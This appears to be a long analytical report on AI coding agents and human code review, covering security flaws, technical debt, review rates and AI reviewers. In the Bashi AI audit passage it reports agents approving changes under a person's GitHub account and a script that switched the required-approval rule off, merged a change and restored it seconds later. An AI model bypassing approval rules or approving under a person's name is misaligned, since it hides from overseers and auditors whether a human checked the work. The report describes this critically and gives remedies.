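| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Flaws per 100 pull requests | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The company could truthfully announce that flaws per line had halved, or that flaws per pull request had fallen by a fifth, even though its software gained twice as many flaws as in the earlier quarter. Wordier code lowers the rate per line, and splitting changes lowers the rate per pull request, without making the software safer. The rates are still useful for judging how carefully an agent writes code. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so a company assessing its exposure should look at the total number of flaws, how serious they are, and whether outsiders can reach them.

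The same thing happened in Endor's results. Of the working code each model wrote, 13% was secure for Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% for Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 produced working code for almost twice as many tasks, so the share of all tasks that ended in working but vulnerable code rose from 39% to 50%. Broken code seldom gets merged, and some of the older model's security mistakes were harmless because the feature didn't work. As agents get better at writing working code, more of their remaining security mistakes can reach users.

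### Using AI to find and fix flaws

The best counterargument is that AI can also remove vulnerabilities, including ones that people wrote years ago. Sun's agents recognised their own mistakes in 70% of cases, and some companies now rank models on how well they find flaws in other people's code. Appen's *Security Benchmark* does this with test applications whose flaws security experts had already recorded by hand. Appen sells human-labelled data for AI, so it has an interest in promoting this kind of test.

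Vercel's *DeepsecBench* scores each model by combining recall, the share of real flaws it finds, with precision, the share of its reports that are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 35.58, in a run that cost $56 and took under four hours. Precision matters because engineers have to investigate every report, so a tool that raises too many false alarms uses up the time it was supposed to save. Vercel, which sells access to AI models, argues that defenders have an advantage over attackers because they know their own code. That's a fair point for private software, but anyone can read open-source code.

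Suppose the team with 40 new flaws a quarter runs a scanner that finds 60% of them, and its engineers fix everything the scanner reports. Sixteen flaws remain, which is fewer than the 20 the team had before it used agents, but twice the 8 that would have remained if it had run the same scanner then. The scanner makes the team safer with or without agents, so comparing the 16 with the earlier 20 hides the effect of the agents' extra flaws.

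Finding old vulnerabilities could shift the balance further. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source infrastructure software, issued 20 security advisories in one quarter of 2026, compared with 2 in all of 2025. The increase more plausibly comes from people looking harder with better tools than from the software suddenly becoming more vulnerable. If so, it's mostly good news, but someone still has to write each fix, and users have to install it before attackers use the advisory to exploit the flaw. More than 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have founded a project called Akrites to help with this work, partly because some critical packages have no maintainer left to do it.

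Using a different model as a reviewer may also help, since models make different mistakes. In the study by Wu, Ge and colleagues, at least one of the six agents produced working and secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best agent alone. A company would get the full benefit only if it knew which agent's version was secure. No agent succeeded on the other 56%, and a reviewer built on a similar model might overlook the same unstated rules. But agents can often recognise a flaw they failed to avoid, so an AI reviewer could do better than these figures suggest.

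None of these studies measured both the flaws that agents introduce and the flaws that AI tools remove in the same codebase, so they can't show whether the tools offset the flaws from agents. A company could find out by recording both, along with how long each flaw stays open. If it wants an AI scanner to replace human reviewers, it should also run the scanner on past changes in which reviewers found security flaws and count how many of those flaws the scanner finds.

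## Measuring rework and technical debt

Suppose the agent fixes the invoice page by writing a new date function, although the project already has one it could have used. The fix works, and no customer or attacker will notice the extra function. But if the company later needs a different date format, a developer has to find and change both functions, and may miss one.

Programmers call weaknesses like this technical debt because they make later changes slower or riskier. Ward Cunningham coined the term in 1992 and compared the extra effort in each later change to interest on a loan. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites 2019 research by Besker and colleagues, in which developers wasted an average of 23% of their working time on technical debt.

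### Four measures and their gaps

Nobody can measure technical debt directly, because the extra work it causes depends on changes that people haven't made yet. Researchers instead count things that tend to accompany the debt.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | Patterns that a checking program flags as likely faults or poor practice | Bad overall design, and how much each warning matters |
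| Cognitive complexity | Branches and loops, with extra weight for nesting, as a guide to how hard code is to follow | Simple code that behaves in unexpected ways |
| Duplication | Share of lines that repeat a block elsewhere, usually of at least ten statements | Short copies, and code that does the same job in different words |
| Resubmitted changes | Commits that authors add to a pull request after submitting it | Anything the reviewer didn't object to |

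All four could easily miss the extra date function because it is short, simple and worded differently from the original, and a hurried reviewer might not know the original exists.

Total warnings and total complexity also grow with the codebase. If a project doubles in size with code of the same quality, both totals roughly double. The number of resubmitted changes depends on the reviewer. A strict reviewer asks for more corrections, so the count goes up even though less debt reaches the main codebase. If a company drops review, the count falls to almost nothing, which the company could mistake for an improvement in quality.

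A more direct test is whether later work on the code goes worse. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, had an agent rewrite part of a project and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. They then gave agents the same follow-up task on the rewritten code and on the human original. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

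Differences in complexity and length between the two starting versions didn't predict which follow-up tasks would fail. Whether the agent had changed how the code handled bad input or errors was a better predictor. For instance, the original date function might stop with an error when a date is missing, while the agent's version returns a blank without warning. These changes explained only a small part of the pattern of failures, but the result suggests that the usual measures miss some of the important technical debt.

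Another measure is how long merged lines last, which Xia and Miller also tracked. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed 854,139 lines in 88 ways. When they compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that code from the agent Devin was changed sooner than human code. Only 3 did once they allowed for a single commit often changing many lines in the same project. When they applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data, whether agent code needed more corrections depended on how they classified the reasons for later commits. That makes the higher correction rate in Xia and Miller's study somewhat less certain.

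### Comparing two changes

Most of the main studies of debt use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose researchers count static-analysis warnings in two groups of projects, before and after one group adopts an agent:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the agent | 400 | 560 | +160 |
| Similar projects that did not | 300 | 360 | +60 |

The adopters gained 160 warnings and the other projects gained 60 without the agent, so the agent's estimated effect is the difference, 100 warnings. Researchers usually work in percentages. Here the adopters' warnings rose by 40% and the others' by 20%, and 1.40 divided by 1.20 is about 1.17, so the estimated effect is a 17% increase.

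The groups can start at different levels, but the comparison is valid only if their warnings would have changed at the same rate had nobody adopted the agent. That would be false if teams tended to adopt agents just as they began a large new feature, since their warnings would have climbed faster anyway. To try to guard against this, researchers choose comparison projects with similar histories and check that warnings were changing at the same rate in both groups before adoption. Neither precaution helps if something else changed in the adopting projects in the same month.

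### A short burst of speed from Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor (807 in the paper's first version, from November 2025) and compared them with similar projects that hadn't. Each adoption was dated by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file, and most fell between August 2024 and March 2025.

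In the first month, projects added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have. Commits rose by 55% that month and 14.5% the next. After that, He and colleagues found no clear gain in code added or commits. Warnings rose by 30% and complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high. Duplication didn't clearly change.

The study then used a second type of model to estimate how a project's size, debt and output affect each other from month to month. The size of the codebase explained most of the growth in both warnings and complexity. After accounting for size, the study found no separate effect of Cursor on warnings, though Cursor still raised complexity by about 9%. So a team that wrote as much code as quickly without Cursor would probably have had about as many new warnings. This is not very reassuring for a company considering less oversight, because the extra code needs checking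 even if each line is no worse.

The debt also slowed later work. The paper's coefficient implies that doubling complexity cuts the number of lines added the following month by about 39%. The paper reports a cut of 64.5%, but that is how much the number would rise if complexity halved. With the same correction, doubling warnings cuts the number of lines added by about 33%.

These effects are too small to explain why the speed gain disappeared. By the same coefficient, the 41% rise in complexity would reduce later output by about 22%. Complexity would have to rise by roughly 300%, or warnings by roughly 500%, to cancel Cursor's whole effect. He et al. suspect that many developers also lost interest in Cursor and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which fits that explanation. But developers may also be more likely to edit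 those settings when they are coding a lot.

The results on debt are less certain than those on speed. In an appendix, He and colleagues repeat the analysis with two other versions of difference-in-differences. Both also find the early jump in output, but one finds no significant change in warnings or complexity, and its estimates for both are slightly negative. He and colleagues think this version may be too imprecise for their data, and they advise caution about the quality results.

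### Agents in projects that already used AI

Three of the same researchers studied coding agents more broadly in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026). They dated each project's adoption of an agent to the month of its first agent-written pull request. They separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI editor such as Cursor.

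In the first group, agents led to a lasting gain, with projects averaging 36% more commits and 77% more added lines after adoption. In the second group, where projects already used an AI editor, commits rose 3% and added lines fell 6% on average, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The second group is probably the better guide for a company considering agents today, because most software companies now use some kind of AI coding tool. But it has only 73 comparison projects, and the result for lines is compatible with anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%, so the study does not rule out a lasting gain in these projects.

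Technical debt rose in both groups. Across the two, warnings increased by roughly 18% and complexity by roughly 39%. Complexity in the projects with AI editors was already unusually high two months before they adopted an agent, so the agent can't have caused all of the increase there.

This study and the Cursor study agree closely on complexity, but they share researchers, a code-checking program and a method. If that program overstates the complexity of AI-written code, both studies' estimates will be too high. He et al. raise a related doubt about the complexity measure, which was designed around what human readers find difficult.

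### What a review after one month would find

Both studies give monthly estimates, so we can compare what a company would have found soon after adoption with what it would have found later.

| | At or soon after adoption | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, commits | +55% in the first month | No clear gain after the second month |
| Agents with no earlier AI editor, lines added | +216% | +49% to +109% |
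| Agents with no earlier AI editor, complexity | +21% | +49% after five months |
| Agents after an AI editor, commits | +16% to +28% in the first three months | −35% after six months |

A manager who reviewed the agents after one month would see output at its highest but less than half of the eventual rise in complexity. In projects that already had an AI editor, the manager could report a gain that later became a loss. The monthly estimates are less precise than the averages, especially for that small group of projects, so the 35% fall is a rough estimate. The early peak in output is much better supported because it appears in both studies.

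Part of the reason is that lines added and commits measure what a team did in one month, while warnings and complexity measure everything that has built up. If an agent adds 100 warnings a month and nobody fixes any, the codebase has 100 extra warnings after one month and 600 after six, even though the agent's work is no worse than before. Those warnings cause extra work even later, when somebody has to change the code that contains them.

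Removing a human check can further exaggerate the first month's gain. Suppose a team normally merges 400 pull requests a month and has another 100 waiting for review. If it drops review and merges the whole queue, the first month's total rises 25% to 500, even if nobody writes more code than usual. The second month's total returns to 400. A company should therefore leave the first month out of its estimate of the gain and keep measuring both output and debt for at least six months.

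### How many problems remain

The rise in warnings would matter less if teams soon cleared them up. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual code problems after 302,579 commits by five AI coding tools, including Copilot, Claude and Cursor. They ran checking programs on the code before and after each commit to see which problems it had added or removed, then looked for the same problems in the latest version of each project.

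The commits introduced 484,366 problems. About 89% were what programmers call code smells, such as unused variables or code that hides every error. Another 6% were likely bugs, and 5% were security risks. Of the 464,900 problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the code.

| Time since the problem was introduced | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
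| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

Older problems are about as likely to survive as newer ones, which suggests that teams make most repairs in the first few months and that problems which survive this period tend to stay. If teams steadily worked through their old problems, the older ones should be much less likely to survive. The four rows cover different commits, though, so the early tools may have made mistakes that were harder to find.

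Liu and colleagues had no human commits for comparison, so the survival rate doesn't show that AI is worse than people. They also counted a problem as gone if someone deleted the whole file, so 22.7% may understate how often teams leave problems alone. On the other hand, two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 problems and found that about 14% were false alarms.

The total also comes from a small share of the commits. Only 9% introduced any problems, and those introduced an average of more than 17 each. A company that tracks its own debt should check whether a few very large changes account for most of it before concluding that its agents routinely introduce problems.

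### Rework by experienced developers

Even if a team fixes its problems quickly, someone has to spend time on them. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied who did that work after GitHub Copilot's trial release in June 2021, which officially supported only five programming languages. They compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, over the year before and the year after the release.

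Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more code and received 4.3% more pull requests. For a given number of pull requests, their authors also made 2.4% more follow-up commits before the code was accepted. Xu and colleagues treat these extra commits as a sign of technical debt. The commits are better evidence of extra work, because a problem corrected before merging never becomes debt.

The effect on experienced developers was larger. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, about ten more a year each, and made 19% fewer commits, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. A company that looked only at total output would see an increase without noticing that its most experienced developers were writing less code.

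Regression to the mean may also explain some of the apparent shift. Xu and colleagues sorted people by how many commits they had made in the year before Copilot. People who are unusually busy or quiet one year tend to move back toward their usual level the next, whatever tools they use, and the paper's equations don't clearly allow for this drift in the comparison group. Copilot in 2021 was also far weaker than a modern agent, and the researchers knew only which languages it supported, not who used it.

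More recently, Rahman and colleagues found that humans made most of the changes to merged agent code, by every count they used. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had earlier found that agents opened about 70% of the verified fixes to their own pull requests. Both findings can be true if agents often repair recent mistakes while people make most of the other changes.

### Written instructions for agents

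One reply to these studies is that the debt comes from using agents badly. Many teams now commit a file of instructions to the project for agents to read before they start work, with rules such as "reuse the existing date functions".

In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the projects in the agent study, comparing those with committed instructions or similar files to those without. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% without such files and 27% with them, while warnings rose by 24% without them and 14% with them. Both groups made more commits, so the projects with instructions didn't keep debt lower by giving up the extra speed.

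The gap is large enough to take seriously, but there are reasons to doubt that the files caused it. Projects with instructions were much more popular, averaging 4,907 GitHub stars compared with 831, and may have had stricter reviewers or used better models. Fewer than 4% of them had committed their first instruction file before the month they adopted an agent, so most had no instructions when they started using it. The gap could also be due to chance. Based on the published figures, the difference in complexity is about 1.3 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold of about 2.

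Agents' instruction files also need upkeep. In a separate sample of company projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams never changed 74% of their agent files after first committing them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found in experiments that agents almost always ran an outdated test command if the file contained one, and followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs. The agents usually recovered and finished the task, so a company that measured only task success wouldn't notice the wasted effort.

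Complexity rose by 27% even in projects that had instruction files, so having one is a poor reason to remove a human check. A team should probably write a good one anyway, since it takes little effort.

### Whether better models will repay the debt

A more ambitious reply is that today's debt hardly matters because future agents will clean it up with very little effort. There is some evidence for this. The AI commits that Liu and colleagues studied removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748). But they did less well on serious problems, adding about 1.5 times as many security risks as they removed.

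Some developers would go further and replace the code altogether. *Design Docs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a tool for modelling the performance of machine-learning systems. People maintain the tool's design documents, and agents regenerate its code from them. This prevents old shortcuts from accumulating in the code, but someone has to keep the documents accurate. The new code also has to match hand-built reference results before it replaces the old version, and most business software has no comparably complete set of results to check against.

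The best evidence on whether messy code hinders agents comes from Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*. They gave agents sequences of three tasks from 50 real Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once on code that included the agent's own earlier changes and once on code with the human developers' changes. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

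Almost all of that gap came from things the agents had already broken. About two thirds of the agent-written starting points failed a test from an earlier task. When the earlier code passed all its tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code (an estimated 2.7 points better on their own, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1).

This result supports part of the optimistic argument, since working code that looks untidy to a person may cause an agent little trouble. It also shows how much the argument depends on good tests. The agents in this experiment couldn't see the tests they later failed, much as an agent at a company can't see a requirement that nobody has written down.

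The result may not hold for larger systems. Half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code, and three tasks leave little time for debt to build up. Patel and colleagues used larger, more complicated projects and did find a disadvantage in code that had passed its tests, although with older models. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* also reports that agents reviewing unhealthy code took more turns and read more material without raising more comments. That could be because the unhealthy files were longer.

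*Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) uses an economic model to argue that faster coding also weakens the case for shortcuts. If doing a job properly takes a developer five hours and a shortcut takes one, the shortcut saves four hours. If an agent can do the job properly in ten minutes, a shortcut saves less than ten minutes. The model therefore predicts that teams should deliberately take on less debt. The danger is debt they take on unknowingly, such as the extra date function, because a team can't decide to fix something it doesn't know about.

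So far, teams don't seem to be repaying technical debt automatically. Models improved a great deal during 2025, yet code complexity in the agent study was still well above the expected level six months after adoption. The teams may have been right to wait if repairs are about to become much cheaper. But a company that removes a check because it expects cheaper repairs is counting a saving it hasn't made yet. It should at least try the cleanup on part of its codebase and measure the cost.

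Agents could also tidy the code without helping the people responsible for it. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, points out that a codebase with little technical debt can still cause serious problems if the team doesn't understand it. Reading each other's changes is one of the main ways developers learn how a system works. If they stop doing this, the code's warnings and complexity could both fall while fewer and fewer people know how to respond when the invoice page breaks.

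## Finding out what human review was catching

When a company drops code review, the faults its reviewers would have caught get through. The harm is small if reviewers found nothing important in a year, but if they were stopping several serious faults a month, a rise in output may not make up for it. The company therefore needs to estimate what its reviewers catch before it drops the review requirement.

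The share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't distinguish a request to rename a variable from one to fix a leak of customer data. A low share can also mean either that the code is good or that nobody is reading it. A team can learn more by going through a sample of the requests and recording how serious each fault was and whether another check would have caught it. If reviewers found 40 faults last month and tests would have caught 30 of them, dropping review would have let only the other ten through.

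Neither figure includes the faults that reviewers missed. To estimate those, a company can plant known errors in some pull requests, make sure they never merge, and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, in a month when they also find 30 real faults. If real faults are about as easy to spot as planted ones, the month's changes contained about 50 real faults (30 ÷ 0.6), and 20 got through. Without review, all 50 would have reached the next stage, two and a half times as many as with review. Because 20 planted errors is a small sample, the true catch rate could easily lie between 40% and 80%, which would put the number of real faults between about 38 and 75.

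The company also needs to know how long reviewers spend reading. If they spent 100 hours to find those 30 faults, each one took a little over three hours to find. That is not much time to spend catching a leak of customer records, but it is a lot for a misprinted date. The time between opening a pull request and approving it is a poor measure of reading time, because it includes nights, weekends and time in the queue.

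Few companies could make this estimate today. Kerner reports that in the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track escaped defects, and 24% said they track no code review metrics. More respondents (30%) said their organisations track how much text their AI tools process.

### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

In March 2026, METR published an experiment on what reviewers catch after the tests have passed. It recruited four maintainers of the open-source Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes their projects accept. They judged 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems in open-source projects and tests are used to grade the fixes.

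METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

The 68% baseline also suggests that a company will overstate the value of its reviewers if it counts every requested change as a fault caught. Other maintainers had already accepted all 47 human changes, so many of the objections to them were probably matters of judgement.

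The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes failed to solve the problem or contained bugs, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for instance because they were too wordy or ignored the project's standards. As Claude models improved, more of their failures fell into this last group. Poorly written code adds to technical debt, but it's much less likely to cause an incident than code that doesn't work.

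METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. An agent that received the same comments might well have fixed most of the problems. But somebody has to write those comments, so the likelihood that agents would do better with feedback doesn't justify removing the reviewer.

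The experiment's limits also make its exact result hard to apply now. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, and current agents would probably do better. The human fixes averaged only about 17 changed lines, so the result may not hold for large features. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, although METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

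Reviewers were still finding similar problems in late 2026. Lamb (2026), who works on the open-source database query engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that he sees a lot of AI-written code that runs correctly but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom. Several rounds of review cut one pull request from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 before it merged. Different contributors also kept submitting patches for particular kinds of query, and each patch introduced bugs that produced wrong answers. Reviewers stopped accepting the patches and started on a general design. Any one patch could easily have passed an automated test, since the mistake was only obvious to someone who looked at the whole series. Lamb adds that people make all these mistakes too.

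### How often a person reads the change

Reviewers can only catch such problems if they look, and estimates differ on how often they do. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer other than the author. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used a looser definition of review and found a much lower figure. In its sample of open-source projects, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review at all fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for human-written ones stayed at about 14%.

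Much of the difference arises because Agarwal and colleagues count comments by the person who started the agent as review, while Amplifying does not. The table's no-review figures are higher than those for February because the table shows who took part in reviews in the average project over the whole period studied.

| Who reviewed the change | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
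| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agent pull requests that had a second reader depends on whether the person who started the agent counts as one. If the agent is considered the author, that person counts, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48% for human pull requests. The share falls to 25.4% if the agent is considered a tool, because that person was then checking their own work. The lower figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to drop the second reader, since a developer who asked for the wrong thing can read the agent's code carefully and still approve it.

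Many of the recorded reviews also come from other agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which compares agent and human pull requests in the same projects, reports that about 71% of the agent pull requests had some review. Agents alone reviewed 57.6% of those and people alone reviewed 8.1%, so only about 30% of all the agent pull requests had any recorded review by a person. About a quarter of the human comments on agent pull requests were commands to steer an agent, such as a request to try again.

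Missing records don't prove that nobody read the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand, and 79.1% showed no feedback to the agent and no corrections by a reviewer. Someone who reads a good change carefully and merges it leaves the same record as someone who merges it unread. The missing records are still a reason for concern, because Xia and Miller found that agent code changed relatively faster in projects that merged more without review.

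### Longer queues and fewer comments

In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the purpose of a change without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change could affect the rest of the system. Two thirds said pull requests have grown. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, has an interest in showing that human reviewers are overwhelmed, but the answers are plausible.

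Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, is the source of the earlier finding that reviews took 91% longer on teams with high AI adoption. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) cites this as evidence that agents produce code faster than people can verify it. That may be true, but reviews could also be taking longer because people are reading more carefully or because pull requests are waiting longer for someone to start.

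Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of longer waits and less careful reading. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in popular open-source projects during 2025. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

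Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had become used to approving agents' work. They point out that approval rates for human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone. But agents were also improving in 2025, and better code should get more approvals and fewer comments. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't separate the two explanations. Planting errors in the code could separate them, because careful reviewers would keep catching those errors however good the rest of the code became.

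Some reviewers may be working harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A company could see this increase even while its reviewers approved most changes with little scrutiny, if they argued at length over a few difficult ones.

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb says maintainers increasingly approve changes that seem to have only a coding agent's approval behind them. The project responded by limiting outside contributors to three open pull requests at a time, closing those whose authors didn't answer comments, and requesting changes far more often. A company with an overloaded review queue can do the same. If agents are producing more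 changes than anyone can read, some of those changes may not be worth making.

### Approvals under a person's name

Even a complete approval record may not show that a person approved each change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) audits Bashi AI, a London credit-analysis software startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an outside audit of how it protects customers' data, and required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main codebase. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges, excluding routine bot updates, met this requirement. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from a Claude Code agent using Manji's GitHub account.

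Manji had set up the process so that one agent reviewed the engineers' pull requests and then approved them in his name, usually with a script that first confirmed that all the automated checks had passed. Sometimes he had made the decision himself and the agent passed it on, and sometimes he left the decision to the agent. He didn't record which decisions were his, so nobody can now find out whether a person looked at the changes in each of the 71 approvals.

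The other 192 approvals came from the accounts of two engineers, but one of them also used agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. GitHub doesn't record this division of work, and it treats a conditional approval like any other. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fix a particular figure, and both were merged without the fix.

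The change-request rate is hard to interpret, as Bashi's figures show. Reviewers requested changes on 2.7% of pull requests before the company began enforcing its rule in late September and on 5.2% afterwards. They may have become stricter, but most of the earlier pull requests had merged without anyone else's approval, so reviewers had fewer chances to object. Merges also rose from 45 to 129 a week as the company tightened the rule. Manji rightly doesn't credit the rule with that rise, because much else changed in the same weeks. If merges rise after a company drops review, it should be equally careful about crediting that decision.

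Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real customer data or extreme values. In one case, a new test had passed the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. Both thought that only reading the changed lines, or approving the same change again after a routine update, added little. A company could use answers like these to cut the least useful reviewing first.

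This is one small company, and the two engineers were answering questions from their manager. But any company whose agents use people's accounts could have the same problem. Bashi's agents could also switch the rule off. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of named people, and letting only people change the rule.

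### AI reviewers as replacements

The case for replacing human reviewers is partly about scale. According to Anthropic (2026), the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. Spending five minutes reading each of those 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 300 people.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can already meet every stated goal of code review faster than people. It keeps human oversight for long-lived design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception could cover a lot of ordinary work. The invoice search from earlier falls under it if nobody has written down that sales staff mustn't see bank details, and the company may not realise the rule is missing.

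*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, April 2026) examined agent pull requests in open-source projects that had received comments but no formal decision. Of those with comments only from people, 68.4% were merged, compared with 45.2% of those with comments only from AI reviewers. In 60% of the 98 pull requests in the AI-only group that were closed without merging, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem.

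Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that AI should assist human reviewers without replacing them. Merge rates are weak evidence for this advice, though it may be good. A reviewer who finds more faults could cause fewer merges, and a pull request that no person commented on may have been unwanted. The researchers also identified important comments partly by keywords such as "crash" and "security", so they could have missed a comment about an invoice showing the wrong month.

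The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on past bugs and found it would have caught about a third of those behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. This is good evidence for adding the reviewer, since those bugs had got past every check Anthropic had at the time. It doesn't show that the reviewer can replace people, because bugs that people caught never caused an incident and so weren't in the test. To justify replacing people, a company would need to run the AI reviewer on changes in which people had found faults and measure how many of those faults it caught. The company would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer that objected to every change would miss none of the faulty ones.

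AI reviewers catch faults that people miss. The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* reports that the share of Anthropic's code changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer. A comment doesn't necessarily identify a fault, but Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a case where the reviewer flagged a change that would have broken a service's login checks. The engineer who wrote the change admitted that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

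The team that builds Claude Code has gone furthest in relying on such tools. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that AI reviewers check every pull request for bugs and security flaws, and a classifier then decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person. The team sensibly tracks both how much human time reviews take and whether reverts or incidents rise, treating a rise as a sign that it has only moved the work from reviewing to repairing.

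From June to September 2026, the team's merges more than doubled while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%, a good result for twice the output. But the team also made it easier to switch off a faulty feature instead of reverting the change, so better reviewing may not explain the whole improvement.

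### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

A second check adds much less if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 faults and two reviewers each catch 60. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second reviewer catches 60% of the 40 faults that the first one missed, so only 16 get through. If they miss exactly the same faults, all 40 get through, the same number as with one reviewer.

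A model that reviews its own code is probably somewhere in between. If an agent misread the request for the invoice page, the same model may misread it again when it reviews the fix. But Sun and colleagues found that agents could identify 70% of their own security flaws when asked to look for bugs. The Claude Code team has a second agent review each change without seeing the conversation that produced it. This should help more with mistakes that arose in the conversation than with mistakes that come from the model itself.

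A bug at Anthropic made Claude Code lose track of its earlier reasoning. According to *The Latticework* (2026), Anthropic later tested its AI reviewer on the changes that caused the bug, with access to all the related code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. Tenki, a software company, argues against depending on one company's models for review. It points out that Opus 4.6 was the current model when the bug entered the code, so the reviewer would have missed it at the time. The advice is reasonable, but a single bug can't show whether Opus 4.6 had the same blind spot as the code's author or was just a weaker reviewer.

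A person who only checks the AI's findings can reject its false alarms, but will probably overlook whatever the AI overlooked. Manji raises this concern about his own company's reviews. To measure the effect, a company could have people review a sample of changes before they see the AI's comments, then compare what the people and the AI found.

### Shared knowledge and deliberate poor work

Wang describes code review as a way to find problems and to build a shared understanding of the code. An AI reviewer can take over much of the problem-finding without building any of that understanding. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete picture of its codebase in mind. That was probably true of most large codebases before AI. It matters more whether each part of the system has somebody who understands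 it well enough to repair it in an emergency.

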